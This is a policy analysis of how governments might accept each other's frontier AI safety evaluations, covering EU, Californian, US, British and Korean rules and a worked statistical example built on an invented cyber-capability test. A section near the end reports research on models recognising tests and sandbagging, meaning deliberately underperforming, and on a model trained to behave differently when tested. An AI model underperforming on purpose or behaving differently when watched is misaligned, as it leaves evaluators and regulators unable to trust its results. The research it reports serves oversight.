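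*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it tests an AI model, demand the source code, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and access to the computers that host it. The Commission's testers can have as much access as the developer's own staff, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. The AI policy researchers Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Before trusting a reassuring result from a foreign institute, the Commission would therefore have good reason to ask how much access the institute had.

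The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, managers, staff or resources they share with an AI company, and any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these criteria excludes foreigners, although the Commission's calls for experts can add conditions. The rule on contracts could count against the best-informed candidates, because an evaluator usually needs an agreement with a developer to see an unreleased model. A foreign expert would still be working for the Commission, and the regulation has no procedure for accepting a test that another government has already completed.

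Using a foreign report against a company would be harder still. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It must also show the developer the documents cited in those findings, with business secrets removed. The developer's chosen outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see fuller versions under strict terms. The Commission can keep other authorities' confidential documents out of the file, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A foreign institute would probably want assurances about disclosure before handing over a sensitive hacking test.

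The Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. If the Commission closes a case without a fine, that means only that it found no grounds for one, and it can reopen the case. The Act has no approval step for general-purpose models, so other governments have no European approval to recognise.

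### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to test its models for systemic risks and to have independent outside evaluators test them too. It may leave out the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

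To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The Code does not require a licence or European nationality, so a developer could choose an American non-profit. This is the broadest route in EU rules for using evidence produced abroad. The developer, not a government, chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office.

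Developers must also give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most tests. Charnock and colleagues object that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, and they propose a common way to classify access. Their criticism is fair, because the Code's examples leave the developer to decide which kinds of access a particular test needs.

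The AI Office then receives a report on the model, including the results, the elicitation method and any outside evaluator's report that confidentiality permits. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a fault in the test affected one run in ten, five random runs would have only about a 41% chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.9⁵). The Office can ask for more samples, and it would need them to find the kind of faults the national institutes found in their joint hacking tests.

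Developers must send this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. If American law kept the results of a model's weapons-related tests secret, the AI Office might not see them. It could then know least about the abilities that matter most, unless its own testers or another evaluator covered them.

The Code lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but only if the assessment was their own. The same applies to the exemption for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Commission published the Code or have completed the Code's full process, and the developer must know it in detail. A good result from a foreign institute cannot replace any of these requirements. If the earlier model later stops counting as safe, the developer has six months to find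 another model for comparison or put the newer model through the full process.

The Code gives the institutes' network a smaller role. When developers list the risks a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the network, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. Information from the network could therefore lead a company to add a risk to its list, but the network's test scores would not replace the company's own tests.

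### Foreign assessors of high-risk AI systems

The AI Act has a clause on recognition, but it covers a different kind of product, high-risk AI systems. These are products or uses in which a mistake could seriously affect people, such as AI in medical devices. For some of them, an independent organisation called a notified body must check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, which is called conformity assessment.

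Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a body from a country outside the EU to do a notified body's work if that country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). The article has applied since 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 39*). The Act's preamble links this arrangement to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, and favours the mutual recognition of conformity assessment results (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*).

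Like the US–EU agreement on drug factories, Article 39 depends on whether a particular foreign body is competent. But American inspectors use American manufacturing rules, whereas a foreign body under Article 39 would have to check products against the AI Act, even if its own country's law required something else.

Article 39 is in the EU AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. General-purpose models have their own chapter, and the Commission supervises them, not a notified body. An agreement under Article 39 would therefore not let a British or Japanese institute assess a frontier model on the EU's behalf. To allow that, the EU could add a similar clause for general-purpose models, but it would first have to define the assessor's job, because no notified body currently does it.

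### What California accepts from Washington

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and take account of national and international standards. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The state does not license the evaluators or approve the model.

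The law also lets California accept federal rules for reporting serious AI safety incidents in place of its own. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules while it does so. If the developer breaks the federal standard after making this declaration, it violates state law. The Office can withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

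This is a small, workable form of equivalence. California would compare two sets of reporting rules, which is much easier than comparing two systems for protecting people, and it keeps the power to enforce the result. However, the clause covers only incident reports, and only federal documents can qualify, so a developer could not use it to replace its published risk assessment with a federal evaluation or to follow the EU's reporting rules instead of California's.

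Companies can still reduce the duplication themselves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample framework for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code and also on SB 53. A company that wrote one document for both sets of rules would save effort, but each regulator would judge it separately.

### Four federal drafts

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

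| Proposal | Evaluation | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Federal evaluations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government could block dangerous models |
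| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators would not need a licence | Government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The treatment of foreign evaluations under any of these bills would depend on the final text and on decisions by a regulator that does not yet exist. Their designs would still affect how easily governments could accept one another's evaluations. The MONITOR Act would create an official approval that a foreign government could recognise. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have such extensive access to a company that the American regulator might have little use for a foreign report, while foreign governments would have a strong reason to want the American one.

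Licensing AI evaluators could help or hinder mutual recognition. If Congress required a licence, a British evaluator's work might not count in the United States unless the evaluator obtained one or the law included a clause like Article 39. Without licences, foreign evaluators would face one fewer barrier, but foreign governments would have to check each American evaluator's competence themselves.

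The three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, though the company said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. If California's law stays in force, a foreign government that wants to fully understand American oversight will have to look at both federal and state law.

### Findings without decisions in Britain and South Korea

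*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, found that the EU was the only member of the network whose institute had a regulatory role. In July 2025 the chairs of the EU's safety code noted that Britain's institute had no regulation to enforce, although they admired its ability to recruit experts. Other governments can use the institute's findings, but they are not legal decisions that a model is safe enough to release.

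South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the government. A foreign regulator could use the reports as evidence, but, as in California, the developer does the assessment and the government does not license the model.

The EU, the United States, Britain and South Korea do not currently issue approvals for frontier models that another government could recognise. A government could recognise a refusal, such as a European Commission order to keep a model off the market, though the GVK Biosciences affair suggests that not every government would.

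### Proposals for recognition between institutes

*Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, appeared on the OECD's AI policy website shortly before the institutes' network first met in November 2024. The think tank had just published a report on how the institutes could cooperate. The article suggests mutual recognition of safety evaluations, under which a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all the others. This arrangement is closer to reliance than to recognition, because an institute could find a result credible and still run its own test.

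*Safer together* predicts that recognition will avoid repeated tests, save resources and reduce costs and bureaucracy for developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) says companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways, answer the same questions repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. A CSIS paper, which received funding from Microsoft, similarly warns that in trade, proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often too expensive.

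Most of these burdens have yet to arise. *Safer together* does not estimate them, and a developer that tests by agreement can turn down an institute that asks for too much. If ten institutes each took the Code's 20 business days, one after another, testing would take 200 business days, or more than nine months. Testing at the same time would shorten this to 20, but the developer's engineers would have to help all ten institutes at once. The case for recognition will become much stronger if several governments make their own tests compulsory.

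Specialisation offers a more immediate benefit. One institute might concentrate on biological risks while another studies how to interpret a model's internal workings. Belfield thinks this could be more efficient than each institute investing a little in everything. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) point out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that sharing results would also help institutes without access to a model.

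#### If a partner withdraws

*Safer together* warns that too much dependence in critical areas of safety could be very damaging, because political shifts or diplomatic tensions could lead institutes to stop cooperating. The warning is about specialisation, but it also applies to recognition. A country that stopped testing for biological risks because its partner was testing for them would have to rebuild a team if it lost access to the partner's results.

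The network's later joint exercises went ahead without the United States because the other members still had their own testers. Had they relied on American results, its absence would have left a gap in testing. A country could reduce this risk by keeping a small team to repeat some of its partner's tests. It would save less, but the team could catch mistakes that would otherwise spread to everyone who accepted the result.

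The article also proposes that the network have a secretariat, which could rotate between members, stay in one country or sit inside an organisation such as the United Nations or the OECD. An international organisation could offer steadier funding and a neutral setting, but with slower procedures. It could maintain records and contacts during a dispute, but could not make a government share its next evaluation.

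#### Secret results and unwilling companies

Developers may resist sharing results even when governments are willing. Adan and colleagues note that companies might be less willing to agree to tests if they knew the results would be shared more widely. Some results also bear on national security, such as how well a model can assist a cyberattack. CSIS warns that the law may stop institutes from sharing sensitive information about models.

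Adan and colleagues suggest secure channels like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange information, and would limit some methods to countries that already share intelligence. This precaution is sensible, but it would divide the network. Britain and the United States could rely on each other's tests for weapons risks, while Kenya, which is less able to run its own tests, might receive only a summary.

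#### Sharing a scale but not a verdict

Under the most practical proposals, governments would accept each other's measurements but make the final judgement themselves. CSIS imagines a common scale for qualities such as robustness, on which each government would set its own minimum according to its tolerance for risk. Adan and colleagues likewise think that the network should not decide how much risk is acceptable. But they also hope that cooperation will produce shared expectations about safety thresholds, and members probably could not agree on a threshold without discussing acceptable risk.

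A similar idea has support in China, which does not belong to the network. The World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026, under leaders from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and Cambridge. The report recommends that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It notes that different benchmarks and risk categories can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and asks evaluators to report a model's dangerous abilities separately from the risk that remains after safeguards.

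The report also assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The researchers scored these as one item, so the figure does not show how many countries could accept a foreign AI evaluation, and that number may be lower.

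Belfield goes further and proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would set standards for frontier AI and check whether companies and their data centres met them, so governments could rely on its inspectors instead of one another's. He contrasts this with an earlier proposal for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as international bodies do in aviation and shipping, although he sees the two as points on a spectrum. To give governments a reason to join, only countries with a certified regulatory system could import the most advanced AI chips.

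Inspecting projects directly would avoid some of the difficulty American officials had in comparing whole foreign systems for protecting research participants. But it would require rival governments to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. His plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and he acknowledges that the case for it would otherwise be much weaker.

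## A worked example: one AI evaluation and two regulators

The case below is invented, including the two countries, the model and all the test results.

Country A's AI safety institute tests a new model shortly before release to find out how much it could help with cyberattacks. In each of 200 tasks, the model works as an agent on a small simulated network, where it has to find a weakness, break in and copy a hidden piece of text. It succeeds in 40 tasks, or 20%. The institute concludes that the model would add little to what attackers can already do and that the risk is tolerable.

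Country B has a small team of testers and a law that lets its regulator restrict a dangerous model. The regulator must decide whether to accept A's report instead of running a full set of its own tests.

### What B needs from A

B needs proof that A tested the version people can now use, because developers may keep training a model and adjusting its safeguards until release. A could record a hash of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer could then confirm that the released version has the same hash. The hash would not cover filters that run separately from the model, so B would also need a dated description of those.

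B also needs to know which tools, instructions and limits the testers gave the agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the information an agent received about its task affected its score more than the choice of model or the size of its budget. A larger budget raised the large model's scores but lowered the smaller models' scores, even though they completed more runs.

The effect of a token limit also depends on which tools the agent has. Seah and colleagues report that when agents in the national institutes' joint hacking tests worked around a missing programming tool, one model used about 13 times as many tokens on the easier benchmark and the other about 120 times as many. If A's testers had combined few tools with a low token limit, the agent might have run out of tokens on tasks it could otherwise solve.

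B could see from the raw logs what the model did in each task, including the 160 it failed. Public reports rarely contain enough detail to check a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on output.

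The scoring rules can change the result even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If A averages ten attempts, the expected score on that task is 10%. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. B therefore has to know which method A used to get the 20%.

The evaluator's competence also matters, and B could assess it much as the FDA assessed European factory inspectorates. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says testers need both technical knowledge of AI and expertise in the particular risk, in this case cybersecurity.

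Independence is harder to judge. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that evaluators may take payment from the developers they test or sell them other services. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and the research organisation RAND, published minimum conditions for outside evaluators. These cover access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. If the evaluator is a government institute, B should also ask whether A's government has a stake in the developer's success, and whether the institute could lose access to future models if it published a bad result.

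Finally, B needs the right to test the model itself, which may depend on another country's government. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, and had then reversed the request. B would want the developer to commit to providing access and A's government to promise in writing not to obstruct it.

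### A check with 50 fresh tasks

B's regulator decides to check A's result on a small scale. Before starting, it should settle what result would change its decision, as France's institute advises in a paper summarised by UK AISI. The regulator's testers then build 50 new tasks of the same kind and run them with tools they choose themselves. The model succeeds in 18, or 36%.

A two-proportion test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the true success rate were the same in both tests:

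- Together, the two teams recorded 58 successes in 250 tasks, or 23.2%.
- The standard error, roughly the size of gap to expect from chance, is √(0.232 × 0.768 × (1/200 + 1/50)), or about 0.067.
- The observed gap is 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16. Dividing it by the standard error gives z, which is about 2.4.
- A z of 2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016.

If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least this size would therefore appear in about one check in 60. B can reasonably infer that the model does better under B's conditions than it did under A's. The p-value is neither the probability that A's result is correct nor a measure of the true gap's size. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

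The evidence is also fragile. If the model had solved 16 of B's tasks instead of 18, p would have been about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If B had planned to restrict any model with a success rate above 30%, its own check would not show whether the model's true rate was above that limit, because the confidence interval around 36% runs from about 24% to 50%. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten slight variations on each of five networks would provide much less evidence than 50 separate tasks.

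A reassuring result would have been even weaker evidence. Suppose the model's true success rate is 20% with A's methods and 30% with B's. A check with 50 tasks would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Even with 200 tasks, as many as A ran, B would find one only about 64% of the time. Spot checks can catch large errors with few tasks, but to catch smaller ones B would have to repeat most of A's work. Reading A's logs is probably a better use of a small team's time.

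### Why the gap does not prove misconduct

The test uses only four numbers, the counts of successes and tasks from each team, and many different causes could produce the same numbers. B can investigate the likely ones in different ways.

| Possible cause of the gap | How B could investigate |
|---|---|
| A's agent had worse tools, less time or poorer instructions | Run A's tasks with A's settings, then with B's |
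| A's test environment had a fault | Read the failed runs and look for missing files or broken downloads |
| The developer changed the model after A's test | Compare the version records and repeat some of A's tasks on both versions |
| B's tasks were easier, or its marking was more lenient | Exchange tasks and mark each other's logs |
| A's testers hid successes or deliberately chose weak settings | Compare the complete logs with the report, and ask for every setting A tried |

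Suppose B repeats A's 200 tasks with A's settings and gets 21%, then 35% with its own tools. Elicitation would explain most of the gap, but B would still not know why A's testers used weaker tools. They may have been short of time, or a minister may have told them to protect a national company, and the logs could look the same in both cases. Evidence of misconduct would have to come from something else, such as deleted runs, altered records or testimony from staff. French inspectors, for example, visited GVK Biosciences before concluding that its staff had falsified heart tracings.

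Differences between evaluators are also common. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had published results for the same model and measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The gap alone therefore gives B little reason to suspect fraud.

B can act on the risk before establishing A's motives. It should read the logs of its own 18 successes to check that the model did not cheat, for example by finding the answers online. If the successes are genuine, 36% is the better estimate of what the model can do on such tasks, because an attacker could use similar tools. A's motives matter more when B decides whether to trust the institute's next report.

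### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

B's requests resemble what a drug regulator asks about a foreign trial, and proposals for AI regulation often borrow from medicine or aviation. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a scheme for licensing frontier models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The regulator would list the requirements for each model, the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them, and release would depend on the results. Dave and colleagues consider medicine and aviation useful but imperfect examples, because AI abilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure.

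#### Models and their tools change within weeks

A tuberculosis drug has the same chemical structure after ten years on the market, but a developer may replace the model in A's report within weeks. Even if the model stays the same, its success rate could rise if somebody publishes a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

B can deal with this by accepting the report only for a particular version and a fixed period, such as six months. It could also agree with A that certain events, such as further training or a sharp rise in the score on a short standard set of tasks, would end the acceptance early. *Certified Safe* similarly proposed that developers receive instructions for keeping a model safe after release. However, A's institute would have to keep testing, and B would have to keep reading its reports, so the arrangement would save less work than a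 single acceptance.

#### Nobody has agreed on an endpoint

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as whether a patient's sputum is free of tuberculosis. Help with cyberattacks has no comparable outcome. A's tasks count pieces of text copied from simulated networks, whereas the danger is that somebody will shut down a real hospital. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers check whether such exercises test real attack skills or only puzzle-solving. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current tests often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world.

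Repeating a test would not help B if the test measured the wrong thing. In 1937, an American company's laboratory cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, which killed more than 100 people. A foreign regulator could have repeated all three checks and still missed the poison.

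Medicine also relies on substitutes for the outcome that matters. For example, regulators approve generic drugs by comparing blood levels, which works because good evidence links those levels to a drug's effects. A and B could agree on a narrow measure, such as the success rate on one type of hacking task, and then study how well it predicts real attacks. Until then, the 20% is more useful for comparing models than for estimating danger.

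Countries may still want different amounts of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building safety arguments from separate parts that developers can select and adapt for each jurisdiction. This could reduce rewriting, but each regulator would still decide how much evidence was enough.

#### The tests may be secret

Some of A's tasks may use unpatched weaknesses in real software, and A may be unwilling to send those tasks abroad. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. A common format would make results easier to compare, but for a hacking test, B may need the sensitive details most.

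One solution is for security-cleared testers from B to visit A's institute, choose 20 of the 200 tasks at random and watch them run. They could check that the tasks were sensible and that A had scored them as reported, without taking copies home. Clinical trial inspectors likewise read hospital records that are not public. The visit requires A to trust B's staff, so it would probably work only between allies.

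Keeping questions from developers does not always make a test better. In a computer simulation of the AI market, Dave and colleagues found that keeping questions private made scores match users' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. The simulation is too simplified to predict what would happen in reality.

#### The model may recognise the test

Patients may behave differently because they know they are in a trial, but the drug cannot. An AI model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A's 20% could then be too low even if the testers did everything properly. B's check might not reveal the problem, because the model could recognise B's tasks too.

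Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored highest, so today's models may score higher still.

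The experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. For Cybench, one of the hacking benchmarks in the institutes' joint tests, Claude Opus 4.6 classed about 60% of the records as tests when asked one question and at least 95% when asked another.

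Evidence is mixed on how models behave once they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

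Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how easily a model can recognise a test alongside the test's results. B could ask A to do this and to make its tasks more like real work. Researchers can also adjust the model itself. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then changed its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which A's institute may have but B's probably would not, so B might do better here to rely on A than to repeat the test from outside.

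#### A's mistakes can harm people in B

B cannot protect its hospitals from attackers abroad by rejecting A's report, so it would benefit from influencing the test before release. It could contribute tasks based on the software its hospitals use, just as countries in an AVAREF joint review can ask for changes to a protocol before a trial starts. B should also check reassuring reports more carefully than alarming ones. A false alarm may deprive B's people of a useful product for a while, but a missed danger could cause much worse damage that is harder to reverse.

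In the Paris declaration, the governments also recognised that laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses borders. But the declaration does not create a way for B to claim compensation, and a law that made the developer pay would not necessarily make A's government pay for a careless test.

#### Few countries can test at all

Many countries have a drug regulator, but most could not run even B's 50 tasks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can assess models rigorously and securely, and that few experts both know the subject well and can draw out a model's abilities. A country with no testers would also have difficulty judging the quality of a report.

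But checking a report takes fewer people than producing one. A country with three specialists could read a sample of A's logs and ask a partner to repeat a few tasks. Governments can also share staff. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information about frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Both already have institutes, so the harder task is to include countries without one. Some could learn by working on a joint test with an experienced institute, as regulators do in AVAREF.

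### Accepting the measurement without the verdict

A's report contains a measurement (the model succeeded in 40 of 200 tasks under stated conditions) and a judgement that the resulting risk is tolerable. B can accept the measurement and reject the judgement. B could also find fault with the measurement and still agree that the model should stay on the market, because 36% might be tolerable too.

Suppose both countries accept that the model would raise the success rate of serious attacks on hospitals by two percentage points. Hospitals in A face 50 such attacks a year, and hospitals in B face 500 because they use older software. A should expect one more successful attack a year, and B should expect ten. A's institute might be right to call the risk tolerable in A, and B's regulator might be right to call it intolerable in B, without either being wrong about the model.

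Their values may also differ. If the developer is based in A, A gains jobs and tax revenue that B does not. Even if each expected one extra attack a year, B might not think the benefits justified it. More testing would not resolve this disagreement, just as better safety data could not settle whether a 16-year-old should be allowed to join a tuberculosis trial.

The Paris declaration is consistent with this division. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluation. Developers would comply, under the oversight of national authorities, with safety standards that those authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" would let one country adopt another's standard, but the declaration does not oblige any country to accept another's conclusion about a model.

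The measurement already contains some judgement. If A's testers limited the agent to $50 of computing per task, they assumed that the attackers who matter would spend no more. This might be reasonable for petty criminals but not for a foreign intelligence service. B should therefore ask A to report which attackers it had in mind, separately from the score and the verdict.

If the logs support it, B could then accept A's 40 successes as an accurate record of what happened under A's conditions. B could use its own 36% as a provisional estimate of what attackers with better tools might achieve, and decide whether its hospitals could cope. A's report would still have saved B most of the work of designing the tests, although B would remain responsible for the decision.
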